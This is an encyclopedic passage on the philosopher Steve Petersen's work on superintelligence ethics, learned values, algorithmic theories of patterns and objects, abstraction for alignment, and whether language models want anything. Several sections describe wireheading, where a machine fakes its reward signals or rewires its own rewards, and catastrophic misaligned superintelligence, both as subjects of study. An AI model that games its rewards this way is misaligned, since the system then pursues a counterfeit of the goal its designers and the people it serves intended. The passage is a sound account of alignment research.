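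Petersen recognized that some goals might be simple enough to program. Designers might define a paperclip by its exact alloy, shape and size, which would leave the machine nothing to learn. He was inclined to think that no superintelligence could have such a simple goal, because the wide range of means it used would make the goal's content more complex. But he was not sure, and wrote that if he was wrong, "we would still be in serious trouble".

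Other philosophical doubts about Bostrom's framework have not removed the worry either. In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2019) examined the framework from four directions, including the possibility of objective moral truths and the messiness of human motivation. He judged the criticisms "far from conclusive". His Philosophical Disquisitions interview, *Haggstrom on AI Motivations and Risk* (2019), covered problems with the distinction between instrumental and final goals, a distinction Petersen had also questioned. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) defended the standard argument for AI risk against two other critics.

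Petersen put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. The figure is low because every step of his argument has to hold. If the argument had six independent steps, each 82% likely, all six would hold about 30% of the time, though Petersen gave no figures for single steps. The other 70% includes futures in which designers deliberately make a machine safe, so it is not his estimate of the chance of catastrophe. He would have given a higher figure before reading Bostrom's book, and he expected Bostrom's own figure to be much lower. Petersen still thought Bostrom more likely to be right, so Niagara University went too far when it announced, in *Dr. Steve Petersen Offers Outlook on Coexistence of Humans & Robots*, that the chapter "rebukes" Bostrom's idea.

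### Blending one goal from many

In *Machines learning values* (2020), Petersen turned from whether a machine would become ethical by itself to how designers could help it do so. He divided the task into three problems: how a system can learn a final goal at all, what determines that goal's content, and which goal it ought to learn. To solve the first, he again proposed making a vague goal more specific through coherence reasoning.

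A machine that learns its goals this way might cheat. If it earns reward for seeing paperclips, it could tape a photograph of a huge pile to its camera or feed the image directly into its circuits. Researchers call this wireheading, and Petersen considered it an extreme form of wishful thinking. Bostrom preferred designs that score the state of the world instead of the machine's sensory input, because a machine built that way gains nothing from a photograph. Petersen suspected that these designs would have the same problem. No machine can track every particle, so it has to learn which features of the world to ignore, and it might learn to ignore the ones that show it failing. If it can also revise its goals, it may drift toward goals that are easy to satisfy, which Petersen's dissertation called "thinkful wishing."

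Petersen illustrated the problem of content with a frog that snaps at a small metal ball flying past. The frog may have mistaken the ball for a fly, or it may have correctly detected a small dark moving thing. Petersen was sympathetic to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that such questions may have no exact answer, but richer abilities leave fewer plausible answers. If the frog also used heat, smell and sound to choose its targets, and moved to a better hunting ground when it kept catching metal balls, it would be more plausible that it was after flies.

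Petersen applied this idea to goals. He proposed giving a machine many simple final values and letting coherence reasoning blend them into one complex value. He called such agents miktotelic, from the Greek for "blended goal". A miktotelic paperclip maker would earn reward for seeing piles of clips, feeling wire pass through its feeder and hearing clips land on the pile. Faking all of these at once would be harder than taping up a photograph.

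He thought people make difficult decisions in a similar way. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa once had to choose between staying at Columbia and moving to Harvard. According to a well-known story, a colleague advised him to apply his own theories, and Raiffa replied, "Come on, Ernest. This is serious." In fact Raiffa and his wife did score and weight ten objectives, then committed to the result in every way except formally to see how they slept for a week. Petersen made up a simpler version with three objectives:

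| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Equal weights | Weights 5, 3, 2 | Weights 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 19 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 20 | 61 | 69 |

Columbia scores one point higher than Harvard if the objectives count equally. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins by 67 (7×5 + 8×3 + 4×2) to 61. Weights of 3, 3 and 4 put Columbia ahead again. The scores alone do not determine the choice, yet people in this position worry about getting it wrong. Petersen inferred from this that some further value, such as happiness, makes certain combinations better than others. The inference is not secure, because people might worry in the same way even if several sets of weights were equally good.

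A designer could also use rules more complicated than a weighted average. One reward might always outrank another, or the penalty for lacking one might grow rapidly over time. Each reward signal can be simple, with low Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data). Finding the best way to satisfy them all would still be so hard that even a superintelligence would have to approximate. Petersen considers this difficulty essential because it gives the machine something to learn.

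Suppose the designers want the machine to promote human happiness. In an example from Yudkowsky, a machine that counted only smiles might cover the universe with tiny smiling faces. If it also counted laughter, contented sighs, brain scans, people's own reports and the absence of coercion, it might look for whatever usually underlies them all, and so discover happiness. Petersen stressed that this only *may* happen.

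The main objection, which Petersen called the recipe problem, is that nobody knows which simple values, in what mixture, would produce a friendly goal. Designers may not be able to find the recipe by trial and error, because a failed superintelligence may leave nobody to try again. The signals could also have the wrong common cause. A drug might produce smiles, laughter, glowing reports and the right brain scans together, so the designers would need to have included some signal that the drug does not produce. In 2017 Petersen had also conceded that multiple rewards are less likely to help against a machine that can redesign itself and short-circuit its rewards internally. This limitation is serious because a superintelligence is the machine most likely to be able to do that.

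A reliable recipe would still leave open which values to aim for. Petersen suggested reflective equilibrium, a method of adjusting general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. For example, designers might give a machine a basic aversion to violence and let it work out from its other aversions when violence is justified. It might arrive at values that humans would recognise as more coherent than their own. But the outcome depends on the values it starts with, so its designers cannot avoid making moral choices. In *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the volume containing the chapter, Symons credited Petersen with pointing out that describing how people respond and act cannot settle those choices.

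### Petersen's growing alarm

By 2020 Petersen was scared and no longer took much comfort from his earlier argument. He called it the best comfort he could concoct in response to Bostrom, but "pretty cold" comfort. In his 92 Report interview in autumn 2025, he counted himself among the "so called Doomers", who worry that people will build a superintelligence before they know how to align it. When the interviewer suggested that several rival superintelligences might keep one another in check, Petersen replied that humans would then be like ants on a battlefield.

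Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had come out a few weeks before Petersen spoke to the 92 Report. Petersen found Yudkowsky's arguments generally good but said he was "not quite the Doomer" Yudkowsky is. By Petersen's account, Yudkowsky no longer expects researchers to solve alignment in time and wants an international treaty that countries would enforce by bombing computing centres that broke it. Petersen was unsure about the proposal. He has kept working on the technical side of alignment, though he said governance might be hard "in an easier way".

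Petersen was least hopeful in the spring after ChatGPT's release, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, seemed to him determined to build superintelligence first. By the time of the 92 Report interview he had a little more hope, because he doubted that the language models of the time had real goals beyond completing text. If they lacked such goals, a dangerous superintelligence might be further off than he had feared. He admitted that this conclusion was very convenient for him and could be wishful thinking.

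## Patterns, explanation and what makes something an agent

Petersen's doubt that language models have real goals depends on what it takes to have a goal. His groundwork for such questions includes a theory of patterns, which he applied first to physical objects and later to scientific explanation. He hopes eventually to extend it to function and to intentionality, the capacity of thoughts to be about things.

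### How to measure a pattern

The theory uses algorithmic information theory, which studies how far a computer can compress data. A string of ones and zeroes contains a pattern if its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it on a fixed reference computer, is less than the string's length. Most strings have hardly any pattern. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter programs, and the same kind of count shows that fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

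Listing a string of "01" repeated 500 times takes 1,000 bits, but a program that repeats "01" might take only 100. If ten bits are flipped at random, the program still works with a list of corrections. Naming one of 1,000 positions takes about 10 bits, but the order of the ten positions does not matter, so the list takes about 78 bits instead of 100. The total is about 178 bits, so the pattern is still present despite the noise. With 300 flips the total would still be just under 1,000 bits, but with 350 it would be about 1,030, which is longer than the string itself.

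This is a two-part code, which adds the length of a hypothesis H to the length of the data D given that hypothesis:

total length = L(H) + L(D | H)

The best hypothesis is the one with the smallest total of bits needed to describe it and to record its errors. Petersen's example is fitting a curve to measurements. A straight line takes few bits to describe but leaves many errors to record. A curve that passes through every point leaves no errors but takes about as many terms as there are points. Extra detail improves a hypothesis only if it saves more bits in recording errors than it adds to the description.

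No algorithm can find the shortest program for every string, so people can only approximate these quantities. Their values also depend on the reference computer, since someone could build one that stores a particular string and prints it on a one-bit command. Petersen proposed using a very small computer with no such built-in bias. He added that measurements on any two standard computers differ by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of the program one needs to imitate the other. That limit helps with large amounts of data, but it could exceed the length of a short string.

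### Objects as patterns

Petersen took his inspiration from "Real Patterns", a 1991 essay in which Dennett defended a mild realism about beliefs. Someone who knows what a neighbour believes and wants can predict much of what she will do without knowing the state of every neuron. For Dennett, beliefs are real because they belong to a pattern that makes such predictions possible. Petersen had been working on compression independently, and when he reread the essay, he found that Dennett was using the same notion of pattern.

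In 2013 Petersen, in *Toward an Algorithmic Metaphysics*, used this notion to say what counts as an object in a very simple world. The world is a circle of about a million cells, each black or white at any moment. A stretch of cells is an object if it meets three conditions:

- It has a program shorter than a cell-by-cell listing.
- No division of it into pieces gives complexities that add up to its own or less.
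- No larger stretch that contains it is equally simple or simpler.

Suppose a row of 10,000 black cells lies next to a stretch that encodes the first 10,000 digits of π. A short program can produce each one, and so can a short program for both, but describing them together is no shorter than describing them separately. The combination is therefore not an object, just as a desk and the Eiffel Tower do not form a third object. The left half of the black row is not an object either, because the whole row is about as simple to describe. If stripes of 5,000 black and 3,000 white cells alternate six times, each stripe is an object and so is the whole striped band, because one loop describes the repetition.

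The main argument for the definition is that it avoids two extremes in metaphysics. Universalists hold that any collection of things makes up a further thing, and nihilists hold that only the most basic things exist. Both are driven to these positions by the difficulty of drawing a principled line in between, which compression can supply. However, part of a row of black cells can wrongly pass the definition's third condition, because a program for 1,000 black cells is slightly shorter than one for 10,000, as the smaller number takes fewer bits to write. Petersen noticed this problem and could think only of "kludgy" fixes.

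A deeper objection comes from the puzzle of the statue and the clay. A lump of clay exists before the sculptor shapes it and could survive the statue's destruction, which suggests that two things occupy the same place. Petersen's definition allows only one object in any place. He reproduced the puzzle with a long string made of the pieces "111", "0010" and "011010". The string is like mere clay when the pieces are in random order, but a regular order makes it like a statue by allowing a further, more efficient compression. He could either identify objects with the programs, which yields two objects, or say that there is one object with two properties. He suspected little depended on the choice.

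In *Composition as pattern*, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2019, Petersen (2018) moved from the toy world to tables and people. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen had argued that things together make up a new thing only when their activity constitutes a life, which would mean that there are people but no tables. Petersen wanted a principle that allows for a table and a person named Robin, but not for a single thing made of both. He proposed that the contents of a connected region make up an object only if the best compression of the whole scene refers to that region.

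The best description of a lump of clay on a table would cover the clay and the table separately, so the two don't form a single object, a "table-lump". The shortest description of a pyramid of identical blocks specifies a block once and then lists where the blocks go, so both the blocks and the pyramid count as objects. Half of a lump of clay is not an object until someone breaks it off, even though nothing inside it changes. Petersen accepted that whether something is an object therefore depends partly on its surroundings, and thought this might be a drawback of the theory.

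Van Inwagen objected by pushing two quarters together on a table and asking Petersen whether he had just made a new thing. Petersen's theory implies that he had, because a description of one coin shortens the description needed for the other. Petersen later remarked that the objection came "from a guy who thinks there are no quarters". That is a fair answer to van Inwagen, but not to someone who believes in quarters and doubts that a pair of them is a third thing. To that critic, Petersen replied that people expect a whole to have a history and purpose as rich as those of its parts. Experiments by David Rose and Jonathan Schaffer found that a hint of purpose makes people more willing to say that things form a whole. Petersen's theory covered only what exists at a single moment, and he left purposes for a later account that would include time.

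### Several explanations of the same data

Petersen had long held that to explain is to unify many facts under a few. Compression gave him a way to measure unification, and he defended the resulting account of explanation against the philosopher James McAllister in *Multiple Patterns, Multiple Explanations* (2023). McAllister had argued in 2007 that compression methods choose a single best model, although the same data often contain several genuine patterns. For example, temperatures at one spot vary by day and by year, follow sunspots over longer periods and rise with climate change. Climate scientists and meteorologists study different patterns in the same readings without either group being mistaken.

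Petersen replied that these patterns are parts of one complete explanation. He defined the proper explanation p* as the program part of the best two-part compression. If several compressions tie for shortest, the one with the shortest program part wins. A pattern p partially explains the data if having it makes p* easier to describe, and the saving in bits is:

I(p : p*) = K(p*) − K(p* | p)

Here K(p* | p) is the length of the shortest program for p* when the computer already has p. The daily cycle probably qualifies, because a programmer compressing the readings as far as possible would include a routine for it. Some patterns may explain nothing. For example, a long string with more ones than zeroes is compressible, but the surplus need not explain why ones are more common.

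The same quantities show how far two partial explanations p and q compete:

competition = [I(p : p*) + I(q : p*) − I(pq : p*)] / min[I(p : p*), I(q : p*)]

pq stands for the two together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the daily cycle saves 40 bits and the yearly cycle 30. If together they save 70, competition is 0 and each keeps its full value. If together they save only 40, competition is 1 and the yearly cycle adds nothing. If they save 60, competition is 10/30, or one third.

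Scientists almost never have the proper explanation, so they cannot calculate these figures. Petersen suggested checking instead whether one pattern compresses what the other leaves as noise. For example, a model of the daily temperature cycle might treat each day's average as noise, and a model of the yearly cycle could then predict that average. He also argued that finding any compression is some evidence of being on the right track, because compressible data are rare. They are rare among all possible strings, but their rarity does not show that a particular pattern belongs to the best description.

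McAllister went further in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (2026). He criticised the tests that Dennett and the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross had proposed for separating real patterns from bogus ones, and argued that all patterns in data are evidence of structures in the world. The alternating string gives this view some support. If 350 of the 1,000 bits are flipped, the 100-bit program no longer compresses the string, but the process that alternated the bits is just as real. A 10,000-bit string with the same error rate would be compressible again. Petersen's requirement protects against coincidences, but it can miss a real cause when there is little data. Martínez and a colleague at the University of Barcelona derived another test for real patterns from conditional complexity, the quantity K(p* | p) in Petersen's formula.

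### Abstraction and its use for alignment

McAllister's chapter appeared in *Dennett's Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (MIT Press, 2026), which Petersen edited with Ross and the philosopher Tyler Millhouse. Penguin Random House's page for the book describes it as the first dedicated to real patterns. Like Dennett, the editors connect patterns in the information-theoretic sense with scientific practice and with the mind's ability to model and predict the world. Petersen's chapter, "Abstractions by patterns", sets out his account of abstraction in terms of algorithmic information theory.

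The 2013 paper had already treated properties as abstractions. To say that two different things share a property is to ignore some information about each and keep what they have in common. Petersen represented a property as a set of possible objects, and connected it with sets S that describe an object x as efficiently as possible:

K(x) = K(S) + log₂|S| + c

Here |S| is the number of members in the set, and c is a small constant. For the alternating string with ten random flips, S could be the set of all strings that differ from perfect alternation in exactly ten places. Describing this set takes few bits and captures the string's regularity. Picking out one member captures the accidents, and takes the same 78 bits as listing the flips. Larger sets can be more abstract. One set might contain black rows exactly 1,017 cells long, another black rows of any compressible length, and a third all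 repetitions of any short sequence.

Alignment researchers care about abstraction because a machine cannot pursue human welfare unless something inside it represents human welfare. *Convergence of abstractions*, a research note, argues that alignment will be easier if the world largely determines which abstractions a learner forms. An AI might then develop a concept of human values close to the human one, and designers could build a simpler system that takes this concept as its target. In a similar proposal, John Wentworth's *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), researchers would first clear up their confusion about agency and abstraction, then search an AI's internal concepts for a good target and direct the AI toward it. A companion note, *Algorithmic abstractions*, starts by defining abstraction as data compression, as Petersen does. In *Steve Petersen seeking funding*, a LessWrong post appealing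 for money for Petersen's research, a friend and collaborator called his theory of abstraction important for several such research programmes.

Petersen's earlier work gives some reason to expect shared abstractions. He argued that members of one species compress the world in similar ways because they have similar brains, and that practical demands would push any evolved creature toward recognising the objects that matter to it. These reasons apply less clearly to an AI, which has neither a human brain nor an evolutionary history, though it may learn from human writing. A concept of human values is also likely to be much harder to learn than a concept of tables, and an AI that had the concept might still not care about human values.

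### Agents that "give a damn"

Since 2025, one of Petersen's main subjects has been what it takes for a system to care. He proposed a project called *Systems that "give a damn"* on Manifund, a site where donors fund research projects. He wrote in the proposal that he met weekly with Wentworth and with Sahil, another researcher interested in agency. He also attended a fortnightly reading group on digital minds, which Bostrom ran with Patrick Butlin and Rob Long. In spring 2025 he gave a talk version of the project at the University of Hong Kong, titled "Desire homuncularism: Agency, ethical standing, and skin in the game".

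Petersen lists several related talks in his CV. At the second ILIAD conference in autumn 2025, he presented "Optimization processes and agents who give a damn" with the philosopher Rosa Cao, and "AI 2037: AI akrasia" with Demski, Sahil and Tushita Jha (akrasia is acting against one's own better judgment). His talks in spring 2026 were "Agents that give a damn" and "Thermodynamically respectable alife" ("alife" is short for artificial life).

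Petersen told the 92 Report in autumn 2025 that he was asking which beings pursue goals for their own sake, and what that means. In an earlier footnote in *Composition as pattern*, he said he would argue that only something built to get by in the world can be an epistemic agent, roughly a thing that knows and infers. This is hard to reconcile with his later willingness to credit language models with a lot of knowledge, since a model trained to predict text is not obviously built to get by in the world. He may have relaxed the requirement, or he may have been using "knowledge" more loosely in the interview.

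### Whether current AI wants anything

Petersen sympathised with the philosopher Keith Frankish's description of language models as "cognitively rich and conatively bankrupt" when he explained his doubt about their goals to the 92 Report. "Conative" refers to wanting. He did not think the models of the time had moral status, or that switching one off would be a serious wrong.

When the interviewer asked about a future chatbot that said it was self-aware and wanted to live, Petersen called such statements weak evidence, because developers can train a model to claim consciousness whether or not it is conscious. Despite his new doubts about whether the right program is enough, he was still fairly convinced that some kind of computer could have moral status, though he thought such a machine might be further off than others expected. His reading group had reached no consensus.

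He also described a future he had been discussing with Sahil, in which intelligence is cheap and everywhere but has no goals of its own. Software might rewrite a statistics textbook around military history for one reader and around improvised theatre for another, or translate a mathematical insight from algebra into topology. People would decide what was worth doing and leave the details to the machines. Because such machines would not want anything, they would raise few of the questions about artificial people who want to serve.

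By late 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. To do this, they must divide the work into steps, notice mistakes and try again, so describing them as completing text is no longer very informative. But success at a long task mainly shows skill at finding means to an end. The user supplies the end, and a different instruction might have led the same system to work just as persistently toward the opposite result. An aim that the system kept when its instructions changed, or gave up something else to pursue, would be better evidence of a final goal.

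One could argue from Petersen's own theory that these agents do want things. If the shortest good description of an agent's behaviour includes a desire to make the program work, then that desire is a real pattern by Dennett's standard, with which Petersen sympathised. Employees also take many of their aims from other people, and nobody concludes that they want nothing. Petersen's dissertation counted even a thermostat as a primitive creature, so if he now requires more of a language model, he has to say what it lacks.

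He could answer that the description should cover more than one task. Over thousands of tasks with conflicting aims, "it does what the instructions ask" may compress an agent's behaviour better than a separate desire for each task. That would leave only one apparent desire, the desire to follow instructions. Petersen's work on agency has to establish whether the agent cares about following instructions or whether this desire is only a convenient summary of its behaviour. The answer matters more for ethics than for safety, since a machine that behaves as if it had a dangerous goal could do as much damage as one that cared about that goal.
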